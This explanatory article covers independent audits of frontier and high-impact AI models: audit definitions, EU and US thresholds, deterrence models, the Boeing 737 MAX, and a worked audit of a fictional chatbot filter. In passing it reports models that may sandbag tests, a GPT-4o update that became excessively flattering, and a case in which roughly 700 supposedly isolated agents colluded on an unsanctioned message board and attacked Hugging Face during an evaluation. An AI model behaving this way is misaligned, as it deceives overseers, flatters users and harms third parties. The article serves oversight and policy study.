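# Algorithmic Audits of High-Impact AI Models: Why They Are Used and How They Differ from Red-Teaming

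## What is an algorithmic audit, and which models count as high-impact?

An algorithmic audit is a systematic, evidence-based examination of an AI system or its developer against stated criteria. The auditor reports a conclusion to people who cannot inspect the evidence themselves. The idea comes from finance and workplace safety. Mökander (2023), in *Auditing of AI*, dates modern auditing to 1844, when the British Parliament began to require company directors to give investors audited accounts. Regulators, customers and AI developers now apply auditing to software that ranks job applicants and to the large general-purpose models behind chatbots. People often mention audits alongside red-teaming, a structured search for failures or harmful behaviour in which testers act as adversaries.

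### The parts of an audit

Suppose a developer says its chatbot's filters block requests for help making a biological weapon. A hospital that wants to buy the product, an insurer pricing the developer's risks and a regulator all have reason to ask whether that is true, but they can't find out from the developer's statement alone.

An audit on this question examines the filter as it runs in the product. The criterion is the developer's claim, though it could also be the developer's safety policy, a technical standard or a law. For evidence, the auditor might send test requests, read the live product's settings, review logs of blocked requests and interview the engineers who maintain the filter. The auditor must work independently of the auditee, the organisation under audit, and Mökander requires this even when a company's own staff do the audit. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler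 and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for independent audits of the leading AI companies, recommends that the conclusion come with the audit's scope, its reasoning and the conditions under which it holds. Those conditions matter for software because the next update may change the filter. The hospital, the insurer and the regulator then rely on the report.

An audit's result can depend on the criteria chosen. ProPublica, a news organisation, examined COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to predict whether defendants will reoffend, and argued that it produced disproportionately many false positives for Black defendants. The developer replied that the tool met a different standard of fairness, calibration, under which a given score means the same likelihood of reoffending in every group. Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, use the dispute to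 show that auditors can reach conflicting conclusions from the same data.

A hypothetical example shows the conflict. In one group, 50 of 100 people reoffend, and in another, 20 of 100 do. A tool marks each person as high or low risk. In both groups, 60 percent of the people marked high risk reoffend, as do 10 percent of those marked low risk. To fit those rates, the tool must mark 80 people in the first group and 20 in the second as high risk. It therefore wrongly flags 32 of the 50 people who don't reoffend in the first group (64 percent) and 8 of the 80 in the second (10 percent). The tool would pass an audit that checks calibration but fail one that compares false positive rates.

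### Assessment, evaluation, verification and audit

Brundage and colleagues distinguish four terms that people often use interchangeably. Assessment is the broadest and covers any effort, however informal, to determine the properties of an AI system or its developer. Evaluation means measuring or characterising those properties, and verification means confirming whether a specific claim is true. An assessment may involve either or both. An audit is an assessment that a qualified party carries out systematically and on the basis of evidence, to give assurance that stated information is accurate or that the auditee meets the standards that apply to it. Assurance is the confidence an outsider can justifiably place in the result, and Brundage and colleagues propose a four-step scale for it, the AI Assurance Levels.

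In the filter example, evaluation is sending a thousand dangerous requests and counting the refusals, while verification is checking server records to see whether the filter was on for every customer in March. Either could be part of an audit, but a refusal rate alone doesn't establish what rate would be good enough or who vouches for the number.

Brundage and colleagues define "frontier AI auditing" even more strictly, requiring a third-party auditor with deep, secure access to non-public information. Much of what is now called an AI audit would not meet that standard, because most outside assessments, by their account, rely on public information and publicly accessible products.

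In *Making Sense of the AI Auditing Ecosystem*, a talk drawing on a survey of probably hundreds of assessment efforts, Bogen (2025) observed that people use "auditing", "red teaming" and "evaluation" loosely, sometimes as synonyms and sometimes for very different work. Her team sorted the efforts by independence and by specificity, which ranges from open-ended exploration to measuring a single metric. The bias audits of automated hiring tools required by New York City's Local Law 144 are highly specific and fairly independent. Bogen thinks they work well for comparing companies but poorly for finding new forms of discrimination, because the auditor computes a metric fixed in advance. She worries that, with such loose terms, a legislature can require "an audit" and a company can supply something by that name without making anyone safer.

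### Outputs, organisations and the levels between

Mökander divides audits into narrow and broad. In a narrow audit, the auditor gives a system many inputs, varies them methodically and draws inferences from the outputs. Ulloa and colleagues, for instance, built virtual agents that searched the web as people do, to compare search engines' results. Outsiders can often run such tests without the developer's permission, so narrow audits are well suited to gathering evidence of discrimination.

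A broad audit examines how the organisation trains staff, assembles training data, tests a system before release and monitors it afterwards. Its advantage is that it can find the causes of problems. If a narrow audit finds that a model serves one group of users badly, a broad one may trace the fault to an unrepresentative dataset or inadequate testing. Mökander considers the two compatible and wants narrow tests built into broader procedures. To check the filter claim, for example, an auditor can send test requests to see whether the filter works today, and review the company's procedures for changing it to get some idea of whether it will still work in six months.

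A finer division comes from Mökander and colleagues in *Auditing large language models* (2023), who propose three kinds of audit for the models behind chatbots:

- Governance audits look at the company that designs and distributes the model.
- Model audits look at the technical properties of the trained model itself, before anyone builds a product on it.
- Application audits, at what others call the system level, look at a product that contains the model, along with its filters, tools and instructions.

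The last of these matters because people use products, not bare models, but Mökander and colleagues argue that some risks are easier to manage upstream. A flaw in the training data can pass into every product built on the model, and the developer is the one who can fix it. It is also a mistake to test a model in isolation and treat the result as a finding about the whole company, which Brundage and colleagues call an "abstraction error". They point out that a model can cause harm without being released, for example when staff use it internally, and a test of the public product would miss that.

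### Who audits, and what they can see

In a first-party audit, a developer audits itself. A second-party auditor has a stake in the outcome, as a customer does, and a third-party auditor is an independent outsider. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) compares internal and external audits. Internal auditors can improve a product while it is still in development, but companies rarely publish what they find, and the public does not regard them as independent. External auditors are more credible, but they may begin only after a flawed system has been in use for some time.

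What an auditor can conclude also depends on how much access to the model the developer gives. The table combines definitions from Brundage and colleagues with typical holders from Vadlamani and colleagues.

| Access | What the auditor can see | Who typically has it |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Inputs and outputs only | Outside researchers, civil society groups, users |
| Gray-box | Some internal information, such as the model's intermediate reasoning, its raw output scores or samples of logs | Trusted third-party auditors, some regulators |
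| White-box | Everything in the model, including its weights (the numbers it learned in training), architecture and training data | The developer's own teams, some regulators |

These levels describe access to the model. A governance audit also needs internal documents, records of decisions and conversations with staff. An auditor could have a complete copy of the weights and still not know whether anyone at the company has the authority to stop a release.

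### How laws pick out high-impact models

A high-impact model is, broadly, one whose failure or misuse could cause serious or widespread harm. Laws define the term either by how capable a model is, regardless of how people use it, or by what a system helps to decide, even if the system is simple.

The European Union takes the first approach for general-purpose models. Under *Article 3* of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act, a model has high-impact capabilities if it can do at least as much as "the most advanced" general-purpose models have been shown to do. Such a model belongs to a class "with systemic risk", meaning risk that could spread widely through the products and services that depend on it. The European Commission's *Article 51* page, which carries the text as of 27 July 2026, gives two ways a model can enter this class. A model can qualify on technical evaluation, and the law presumes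 that it does if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). The Commission can also designate a model with equivalent capabilities or impact. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), a post on the law blog Technology's Legal Edge, explains that a developer may contest the presumption by showing that its model's actual capabilities pose no systemic risk.

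A common rule of thumb gives a sense of the number. Training takes about six operations for each parameter (each adjustable number in the model) and each token (a word or piece of a word) of training text:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 17 trillion tokens of text takes about 1.02 × 10^25 operations, just over the 10^25 threshold.

The definition refers to "the most advanced" models, which improve every few months, but the 10^25 threshold stays fixed until the Commission amends it. In April, Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported that tens of models would probably cross the threshold within months, and that the Commission had not committed to an update although experts and EU governments had urged one. The July text still has the original figure. Over time, the presumption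 will therefore cover more models that are far from the frontier, and their developers will have to argue that it should not apply.

The US federal government uses the second meaning. OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, an April 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office, directs agencies to apply minimum risk practices to "high-impact AI". OPM's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process*, guidance from the government's personnel office, turns the definition into a two-part test. The AI's output must serve as a principal basis for a decision or action, and that decision or action must have a legal, material, binding or significant effect on one of the interests the memorandum protects. Those interests include civil rights, privacy and access to education, housing, insurance, credit and employment, according to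 ML Strategies' *OMB Issues New Guidance* (2025). South Korea's AI Basic Act also uses "high-impact AI" in this sense, for systems that can significantly affect life, safety or basic rights in fields the act lists.

Whether a use counts as high-impact depends largely on whether the AI's output is a "principal basis" for a decision. In OPM's view, an official who independently reviews the supporting data, evaluates the logic and then adopts the AI's work has generally made the decision on some other basis, so the use falls outside the definition. Human oversight alone does not exempt a use. The same hiring tool could therefore be high-impact in one office and not in another, depending on how carefully someone reads its output, which an outside auditor would find hard to observe.

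A model can meet one definition without meeting the other. A small program that ranks applicants for federal jobs may be high-impact under the US federal definition, yet fall far below the EU threshold of 10^25 operations. (The EU regulates hiring tools separately, as "high-risk" systems.) A very large model that an agency uses only to tidy up meeting notes can exceed the EU threshold without being high-impact under the US definition.

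To identify the most capable models or their developers, lawmakers can set thresholds based on compute, revenue or spending, or capability. Brundage and colleagues use capability, defining a frontier model or system as a general-purpose one no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of tests. They concede that compute and money are easier to administer and more predictable for companies, which helps explain why regulators prefer them. As an example of how a proxy can fail, Brundage and colleagues cite early rules that measured the compute used in pre-training, the first and longest-established stage of training. Developers now gain more than they did from reinforcement learning, a later stage that rewards good answers, and from letting a finished model compute for longer on each question. The EU's cumulative count of training compute can include reinforcement learning, but it excludes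 the compute used once the model is in use.

Revenue measures the size of a company, which is a better guide to whether it can afford an audit than to what its model can do. Capability is the closest measure of the danger itself, but somebody has to test a model before the law can classify it. A general capability score can also miss a specialised model, such as one trained on biological data, that is dangerous but does badly on broad tests. Brundage and colleagues suggest adding separate thresholds for specific risks of that kind.

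### From discrimination tests to frontier developers

The oldest direct ancestor of the algorithmic audit is a field experiment in which two testers who differ in only one respect, such as ethnicity, approach the same landlord. Researchers compare how the landlord treats them over many such visits. Social scientists have run such studies since the 1950s. In a well-known 2004 variant, which Mökander describes, Bertrand and Mullainathan answered job advertisements with invented résumés and varied only the names. Résumés with white-sounding names were 50 percent more likely to get a callback than similar ones with Black-sounding names.

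In 2014 Sandvig and colleagues proposed applying the method to algorithms, in a paper that Mökander credits with starting the present field. *Can AI be Accountable?* (Kun, 2025) summarises their suggestions, which ranged from reading a system's code to having real or simulated users interact with it and recording how it responded. The second approach let researchers examine online platforms from the outside. Buolamwini and Gebru took a similar approach to face analysis in 2018 and found that systems that classify people's gender from photographs were significantly more accurate for lighter-skinned men than for darker-skinned women.

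Outsiders did all of this work, and much of it was adversarial. Mökander notes that audit studies in the social sciences developed alongside activist research, which aims to expose injustice, whereas commercial auditors aim to reassure. Algorithmic auditing has inherited both aims. In 2020 Raji and colleagues published a framework for companies to audit their own systems. Verma and colleagues cite it when describing how internal teams check code, training data and model quality before a company decides whether to deploy a product. In 2021 New York City enacted its hiring law, which gave a commercial market for bias audits a legal basis.

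Frontier developers came last. In an open letter that *Auditing large language models* quotes, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that it was important for efforts like his company's to "submit to independent audits before releasing new systems". In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues wrote that probably only a few hundred people worked full-time on outside safety evaluation of frontier AI, most of them at a handful of non-profits and government institutes. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had about 15 to 20 staff, while the UK's AI Security Institute had more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year. The non-profits began coordinating in public only in December 2025, when they founded the AI Evaluator Forum to work on shared standards.

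## Why audit a model before release instead of relying on the developer's own report?

Frontier developers already test their models before release and publish some of the results in system cards, which describe a model's abilities, risks and safeguards. An audit adds expense and time to that process. The case for accepting both rests on four premises:

- People outside the company bear risks from the model but cannot inspect it.
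- Fuller publication would not close the gap, because some key details are confidential and many take an expert to interpret.
- The developer gains from a favourable verdict on its own model.
- Nobody can undo some of the harms that follow a release.

If these points hold, an independent expert with inside access should check the developer's claims before release. The timing depends on the point about irreversible harm. Without it, an audit six months after launch might work just as well.

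### What outsiders cannot see

Suppose a system card reports that a model refused 99 percent of dangerous requests. A bank that wants to build on the model can't tell from that number how the testers chose the requests, whether the result carries over to real customers, or whether the company ran a harsher test and left it out. Brundage and colleagues find gaps of this kind throughout public reporting on frontier models. In an interview with Kahn (2026), for *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*, Miles Brundage, who spent seven years at OpenAI, said that AI companies "kind of write their own rules" on outside testing. Brundage left in October 2024, and California and New York have since passed laws on frontier developers' safety. Such laws generally require a company to have a safety policy but set few requirements for what it must achieve.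 (Brundage is an advocate here. He now runs AVERI, a non-profit that promotes independent audits and counts a specialist AI insurer among its funders.)

Outsiders can test a public chatbot for discrimination, but they can't see how a company guards the model's weights, what its staff do with unreleased models, or whether managers overruled a safety team.

Developers have reasons not to publish all this. A full account of how a model might help someone build a biological weapon, and of the filters meant to prevent it, would help an attacker. Trade secrecy, privacy law and export controls restrict the disclosure of other details. Brundage and colleagues expect the share of undisclosed information to grow, partly because companies may keep their most dangerous systems for internal use or selected customers, and partly because more capable models may deliberately underperform in tests.

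A company can also use confidentiality as an excuse to withhold an embarrassing result by labeling it "security-sensitive". Brundage and colleagues agree that developers could and should publish more than they do. An auditor who has read the unredacted report can at least judge whether the redactions are justified. The auditor can also interpret technical evidence for many readers at once, so that fifty hospitals, for example, don't each have to hire someone to evaluate the same model.

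### The developer's interest in the verdict

The company that decides whether a model is safe enough to release loses money if it decides against release. Brundage and colleagues describe pressure on safety teams to narrow the scope of their tests or sign off early to keep a launch on schedule. Even a well-meaning team can dismiss its doubts when everyone on it has worked on the same product for a year.

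A developer has reasons to be honest too, because a model that fails in public drives customers away. But a model can also hurt people who were never customers, such as the victims of a cyberattack it helped plan. Customers also struggle to reward care they can't observe. A careless developer can make the same safety claims as a careful one while spending much less on safety, which lets it charge lower prices. Economists call this adverse selection, and a credible audit reduces it by helping buyers tell the two developers apart.

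There is some direct evidence that outside testers find problems developers miss. The UK's AI Security Institute and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested models before release and found safety problems, which the developers then fixed. This supports independent testing, but it is weaker evidence that developers hide problems, because these developers volunteered for the tests and acted on the results. An outside auditor paid by the developer also has a conflict of interest.

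### Harm that a developer cannot reverse

A developer can't recall a model's weights once they have been published or stolen, because other people will have copies. A developer that keeps the weights and sells access online can withdraw a faulty version, as OpenAI did in April 2025 with an update that made GPT-4o excessively flattering. Withdrawal prevents further harm, but it doesn't restore files an AI agent has deleted or take working attack code away from a criminal.

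The premise is strongest for open-weight releases and for rare, severe misuse. It is weak for everyday errors that a developer can find and correct after launch, so the argument does not support requiring a deep audit before every release. But Brundage and colleagues designed their proposal for models whose weights stay private, and they think only part of it applies to open-weight models.

Other industries often introduced pre-sale checks only after people had died. The United States began requiring approval of new drugs before sale after the 1937 sulfanilamide disaster killed more than 100 people. In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage suggests that scrutiny of a technology typically either rises sharply after a deadly incident or grows slowly over decades. He used AI systems to produce the scores behind this claim and warns readers not to take the details too seriously.

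### Boeing's 737 MAX

The best-known recent failure of self-certification comes from aviation. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify every new US aircraft design, but it can legally delegate much of the checking to the manufacturer's employees, who act on its behalf. The FAA meant to delegate well-understood, low-risk items and check new or safety-critical designs itself.

The FAA delegated far more of the 737 MAX's certification to Boeing. The House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) reported that Boeing's staff were responsible for 28 of 87 certification tasks in 2013 and for 79 of 91, or 87 percent, by November 2016. Brundage and colleagues write that Boeing itself certified 96 percent of the aircraft's parts. Fierce Sensors' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of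 FAA oversight* reports that the delegated work included plans that covered MCAS, new flight-control software that could push the aircraft's nose down without the pilot's command.

MCAS relied on a single sensor that measured the angle of the wing to the oncoming air. A Boeing engineer questioned this in December 2015, and the committee concluded that Boeing either dismissed such concerns or failed to address them adequately. In several cases, the employees acting for the FAA did not pass on important safety information because no rule required them to. In an internal survey in November 2016, 39 percent of them reported "undue pressure". Brundage and colleagues report that 29 percent feared consequences if they raised safety concerns. The FAA certified the aircraft four months after the survey. Two of the planes crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people.

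The Department of Transportation's inspector general later found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process. But the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash, and the delegation programme's structure did not ensure that Boeing's representatives were independent enough. These findings carry extra weight because the inspector general's office is non-partisan, while the committee's Democratic staff wrote the House report.

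Similarly, an AI developer's safety team might find a problem while its managers control what outsiders hear. Requiring the developer to give auditors the team's findings and let them interview its members in private would address this.

The 737 MAX case also points to two weaknesses of audits. The FAA, an outside body with legal powers, reviewed the aircraft and missed the danger. The inspector general had already found that the FAA's oversight of delegated work often focused on minor matters such as paperwork errors, and that the agency had no good way to decide how many staff that oversight needed. An AI auditor with too few experts could fail in the same way. Boeing and the FAA also said the aircraft complied with the rules, so even a competent audit against those rules alone might have passed it.

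The case also does not prove that delegation always fails. The FAA had relied on it for more than 50 years, and US airlines had only one passenger death from 2010 to 2018. In 2020, Congress kept the system but limited self-certification of safety-critical parts and strengthened whistleblower protections.

### How audits deter

An audit can change a developer's behaviour before the auditor arrives, because a company that expects an inspection has a reason to fix problems first. A simple model shows how strong that reason is. Let *k* be what a developer gains by cutting a corner, such as skipping a month of safety tests. Let *p* be the chance that someone detects it and *F* the fine that follows. A developer that cares only about money complies if

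*k* < *p* × *F*

With an 80 percent chance of detection and a $1 million fine, the expected penalty is $800,000. This deters a developer who would gain less than $800,000 by cutting corners, but not one who would gain $5 million.

A lawmaker can raise either the fine or the chance of detection. A 10 percent chance of an $8 million fine has the same expected cost as an 80 percent chance of a $1 million fine, and it requires far fewer inspections. If the chance of detection is 80 percent, the fine must be $125 million to make a company take full account of a $100 million harm. But a company can't pay more than it owns, so when the harm is larger than the developer's total worth, no fine is big enough and the regulator has to rely on detecting the problem in time.

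Fines are often far too small to matter. In a settlement that took effect in 2016, Boeing paid the FAA $12 million to resolve 13 investigations into its compliance. The House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee pointed out that Boeing had made more than $80 billion in gross profit over the period in which most of the violations occurred, so the fine came to about 15 cents for every $1,000 of that profit.

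What deters a large company is mostly everything else it stands to lose. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) writes the condition with an extra term, *k* < *p* × (*F* + *L*), and *L* can stand for those other losses. If exposure would cost a developer $200 million in cancelled contracts, the $1 million fine in the example hardly matters, and the threshold rises from $800,000 to about $161 million. Several groups can impose such losses:

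- Business customers can refuse to buy a model that no one has audited. This has no hold on a developer that sells little or nothing, such as Safe Superintelligence Inc., which does not prioritise outside deployment.
- People whom a model harms can sue, although courts have not settled what counts as reasonable care by an AI developer.
- Insurers can charge more or refuse cover, and some already exclude AI-related harm. They are better placed to price ordinary failures of AI products than the deeply uncertain risks of frontier development.
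- Investors can ask for an audit before they put money in, to avoid taking on a risk they don't know about.

Some of the damage, however, falls on competitors. After a Chinese producer sold baby formula contaminated with melamine in 2008, consumers distrusted Chinese milk in general for at least a decade. A developer that weighs only its own losses will therefore take more risk than the industry would want.

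Levin (2020) reported in *Boeing crashes were the “horrific culmination” of multiple mistakes, House report says* that the 737 MAX crashes cost Boeing billions of dollars and led to the grounding of its best-selling jet. If the prospect of such losses did not deter the company, its managers either thought exposure unlikely or did not realise how dangerous the software was. The House committee concluded that the chief project engineer had approved the software, MCAS, without fully understanding it. In the inspection model, a company knows when it is cutting a corner. When a company doesn't know, no penalty will help, and an audit is useful only if the auditor finds the flaw.

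The timing of an audit also matters in the model. The condition above assumes that a developer keeps its gain even when caught, which is realistic if the product has been on sale for a year. Suppose instead that the audit takes place before release and somebody can delay the launch. The developer then keeps the gain only if it escapes detection, so it complies if (1 − *p*) × *k* < *p* × *F*. With the same 80 percent chance and $1 million fine, the threshold rises from $800,000 to $4 million. *Governing AI Forgetting* (2026) models a related penalty for audits that check whether a company has removed particular data's influence from an AI system. A company that fails pays a fine and must also make the correction, which lowers the system's performance.

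An 80 percent chance of detection is optimistic because auditors rarely check everything. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* gives an example in which an auditor inspects 8 of an organisation's 20 controls. If the auditor spots a fault in an inspected control 80 percent of the time, the chance of catching any given fault is 0.8 × 8/20, or 32 percent. Over three yearly audits, it rises to 1 − 0.68³, or about 69 percent. With a single audit, a $1 million fine would deter only gains below $320,000.

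That calculation assumes the auditor draws a new random sample each year. If the auditor inspects the same eight controls every year and the company knows which ones, the company can neglect the other twelve indefinitely. A 69 percent chance of detection over three years is also of little help when a flawed model goes on sale next week. The paper recommends automated checks and sampling focused on the most likely faults, both of which make each audit more likely to detect a flaw.

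### Audits and the alternatives

Governments have other ways to make developers careful, and most of them work better in combination. The table sets out how they fit together.

| Measure | What it contributes | What it needs from the others |
|---|---|---|
| Audit | An independent check of non-public evidence | Specific public claims to test, staff who can speak freely, and someone with the power to act on the findings |
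| Public disclosure | A record that anyone can compare and criticise | An auditor to confirm that the record is accurate and the redactions are fair |
| Liability | Compensation for victims and a reason to take care | Evidence of what the developer knew and did, from audit records or insiders |
| Licensing | The power to stop a release | Test results, and standards to judge them by |
| Whistleblower protection | Information that managers have kept from auditors | An authority or auditor able to investigate it |

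An audit that only verifies a developer's claims has little value if the claims are vague. Brundage and colleagues give the example "we thought about safety before deploying this system", which a developer could truthfully say about a dangerous product. Disclosure rules can force developers to make claims specific enough to test, and auditors can also judge a company against outside standards.

Liability applies to harms that no auditor thought to look for, but it usually comes after the damage and may exceed what the company can pay. A good audit record can help either side in court by showing that the developer ignored a warning, or that it took every reasonable precaution and a user was at fault. Some people have proposed shielding developers from lawsuits if they submit to audits. Brundage and colleagues warn that a broad shield in return for a shallow audit would leave almost everyone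 worse off.

Licensing is the most direct way to prevent irreversible harm, because a regulator can withhold permission. Brundage doubts that government approval before deployment will often be the right approach for AI. He and his co-authors think most governments struggle to hire enough specialists and to keep up with the technology. The FAA's certificate for the 737 MAX was such a licence, and its reliability depended on how well the FAA understood the aircraft. But if no regulator can block a release, a developer can read an unfavourable audit report and release the model anyway.

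Whistleblowers can reveal what a company has chosen not to write down. Senate Commerce Committee staff began hearing from aviation whistleblowers in April 2019, weeks after the second 737 MAX crash. The first disclosures were about pilot training and certification. Boeing engineers had raised objections inside the company years earlier. Legal protection makes such objections more likely to reach an outsider while there is still time to act, although employees can report only what they know.

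### Harm before release, and change after it

The main objection to an audit at release is that it comes too late. Developers use new models internally before release to write code, run experiments and help build the next model. During that period, a thief can steal the model's weights, and a model with access to company computers can do damage by itself.

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR (2026), an independent evaluator, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The harm to another company came from a test rather than a product launch, so an audit that only has to be finished by release day would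 not prevent this kind of incident.

The other half of the objection is that the product keeps changing after launch and users find new uses for it. Brundage and colleagues accept that an accurate audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks.

They propose auditing at several stages and stating the conditions under which each conclusion expires. Auditors would examine what changes slowly, such as who has the authority to stop a release, once or twice a year. A large training run, a launch or a serious incident would prompt a separate review. Automated monitoring would cover what changes fastest, such as the model's behaviour and the settings of the live product. *Why AI Needs Independent Auditors, with Miles Brundage* (Rozenshtein and Brundage, 2026) discusses a related proposal to audit the organisation rather than each model, which would make the release date less important.

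Under this scheme, an auditor who reached a conclusion about a chatbot's biological-weapons filter would specify the model version, filter settings and products it applied to. If the company replaced the filter a month later, that conclusion would lapse until an auditor reviewed the new filter, but the findings about the company's chain of command would stand. Information-security certificates and aviation approvals already work somewhat like this, because holders must maintain the required controls or seek an amendment when their operations change.

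The reply is sound in principle, but some of what it calls for doesn't exist yet. Experts have not agreed on how large a change should void an audit's conclusion. If every small update did, the audit would never end, and if only a new model did, a company could weaken a filter and the conclusion would still stand. Monitoring also has to be fast. *Mean field games as a tool for AI safety* (2026), a mathematical analysis of the Hugging Face incident, reports that the alert came a week after the agents' message board had wound down. The analysis considers planting false data as a tripwire to expose any agent that touches it. To meet the objection fully, auditors would also have to review a powerful model before staff or automated agents get wide access to it, which may be months before any launch.

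### Cost and delay

Brundage and colleagues estimate, with "very high uncertainty", that an audit at the lowest of their four assurance levels would cost about $300,000 to $600,000 and take from a few weeks to a few months. An audit at the next level might cost $1 million or more and take several months. The two highest levels, which require continuous access, could cost several million dollars a year.

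Those fees are small for a company that spends billions on computing, though not for a start-up. Delay can cost much more. If a new model would bring in $10 million a week, a six-week wait would cost $60 million, a hundred times the top fee for a basic audit. Users would also lose six weeks of the model's benefits. Developers release new models every few months, so an audit that took several months before each launch could use up much of a model's commercial life.

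Auditing in stages also helps, because an auditor who already knows the company's procedures, security and earlier models can concentrate on what is new when a launch approaches. Automated tests can shorten the work further. The depth of the audit can vary with the stakes. Brundage and colleagues recommend the lowest level as a minimum for frontier AI and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

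Competition can discourage voluntary audits, because a careful developer pays for them and launches later, while a rival that skips them may win its customers. This is an argument for requiring audits of every frontier developer. But if audits are required before there are enough qualified auditors, firms may turn out large numbers of poor audits to meet the deadlines, a risk Brundage acknowledges.

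## How is an audit carried out?

An audit of an AI developer follows much the same steps as an audit of a company's accounts. The auditor and the developer agree on what to examine, the auditor gathers and tests evidence, the developer gets a chance to correct factual mistakes, and the auditor reports a conclusion. For example, a fictional developer called Pellam claims that its chatbot's safeguards block at least 99 percent of requests for help making a biological weapon, and it hires an auditor to check this over twelve weeks.

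### Scope and criteria

Pellam offers its model in four forms: a public app, an interface that other businesses build on, a version with looser filters for a drug company's researchers, and an unfiltered version for its own staff. It proposes an audit of the app alone. The auditor persuades it to add the business interface, and they sign a contract that sets the scope, the purpose and each side's duties. The auditor will state in the report that the other two versions were excluded and explain why. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors keep the right to change the scope during an audit, because some problems appear only after the work has started.

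The claim is still too vague to test. It could refer to the requests on Pellam's own test list, those that real users send, or attempts by someone determined to get through. Frontier AI has no generally accepted criteria for this, so the auditor works with biosecurity specialists to define which requests the claim covers, including disguised and translated ones, and what counts as a block. The auditor then writes down the questions, measures and pass mark before running any test. Scientists call this pre-registration, and it keeps people from adjusting the pass mark to suit the results. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) also starts from claims, proposing that outside evaluators try to verify or falsify what a developer says about the risk of its models covertly working against it.

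Auditors use statistics to set the pass mark. Vadlamani and colleagues treat auditing as monitoring, under uncertainty, whether a system breaks a set limit. Pellam's limit is a failure rate of 1 percent. A filter that failed at exactly that rate would block *n* randomly chosen requests in a row with probability 0.99^*n*. For 50 requests, this probability is about 60 percent, so 50 blocks in a row would be weak evidence that the filter meets the limit. The probability drops below 5 percent at 299 requests. In a sample of 1,000, the auditor can accept at most four failures and still be 95 percent confident that the true rate is under 1 percent. These calculations assume that the sample represents the whole class of requests.

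### Evidence and interviews

The auditor next sends Pellam a list of what to provide. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, use four categories of evidence, which would look like this at Pellam:

- Structural evidence, such as organisation charts and board minutes, shows who is supposed to be able to stop a release.
- Procedural evidence, such as the test protocol and the filter's specification, shows how the safeguards should work.
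- Operational evidence, such as interviews and incident records, shows what staff do in practice.
- Technical evidence, such as logs, settings and test results, shows how the software behaves.

An auditor who has only structural and procedural evidence can judge whether the safeguards are well designed but not whether they work. When METR reviewed a 2025 pilot risk report from the developer Anthropic, the evidence included capability test results, information about safeguards, the observed behaviour of deployed models and some non-public material.

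Pellam at first refuses to hand over its incident records and gives no reason, but it later relents. Brundage and colleagues recommend that when a company refuses without explanation, the auditor infer that the records are unfavorable, as financial auditors may when a client withholds evidence.

Documents are rarely enough on their own, so auditors also interview staff. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, says in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that an auditor with a million documents can get no more done than an auditor with none. "These auditors need access to people, primarily," he said. At Pellam, an engineer mentions in an interview that the team loosened the filter in February, after biology students complained that it was blocking their homework questions. The auditor looks up the decision and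 finds that a manager approved it eleven days after the change took effect, although Pellam's policy requires approval beforehand.

### Testing the claim

Pellam's 99.4 percent block rate comes from an internal test in which 12 of 2,000 dangerous requests got through. The auditor re-runs 400 of the 2,000 requests, chosen at random, and 3 get through. That is close to the expected 2.4, so Pellam seems to have run the test as described.

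Repeating the same test wouldn't show whether it was too easy, so the auditor writes 1,000 new requests, some in other languages or spread over several messages. The auditor runs them where Pellam's staff can't see them, because the staff might otherwise block those particular requests without fixing the underlying weakness. This time 30 requests get through, which makes the block rate 97.0 percent. The auditor could accept at most four failures.

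The auditor still has to check that the system under test is the one customers use. Vadlamani and colleagues cite the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which cars ran cleaner when their software detected an official test, as a warning about tests that a company can manipulate. An AI developer can also test a different system from the one customers use by accident. The auditor therefore compares the two systems' model versions, filter settings and rules for routing requests between models. Brundage and colleagues also suggest checking statistical signatures, which are patterns in a model's outputs that can identify it.

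At Pellam, the model matches but the filter does not. At busy times the app sends some requests through a smaller, faster filter, which stops only 90 percent of the auditor's dangerous requests. The auditor estimates from a week of logs that this happens to one request in five. The block rate in the live app is then

0.8 × 97.0% + 0.2 × 90.0% = 95.6%

This figure is for the auditor's requests, which are harder than most. It is also based on the assumption that dangerous requests are as likely as others to arrive at busy times.

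### Findings, corrections and the report

For each finding, the auditor states the criterion, the evidence, the likely cause and a recommendation, then sends Pellam a draft. Brundage and colleagues want companies to be able to correct errors and add missing context at set points in the process, without influencing the conclusions. They recommend keeping a record of the company's replies and using arbitration or a similar procedure for disputes the two sides can't settle.

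Pellam objects to two findings. It produces a full month of routing records, which show that the smaller filter handled one request in ten. The auditor checks the records and raises the live block rate to 96.3 percent. Pellam also asks the auditor to delete the finding about late approval, because it has since fixed the process. The auditor keeps the finding because it was true for the period under audit, but prints Pellam's reply next to it.

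Fixes made during a review can leave readers unsure which version the reviewer judged. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR took account of changes it expected Anthropic to make to its February 2026 risk report. METR also wrote a separate review of the report as it stood on 27 April.

The final report on Pellam covers the scope and exclusions, the level of assurance, the conclusions, the reasoning behind them and the recommendations. The auditor concludes that the evidence does not support the 99 percent claim for the app as Pellam configured it during those twelve weeks. Pellam's board and senior executives receive the full text. The public gets a summary and the auditor's statement that it is fair.

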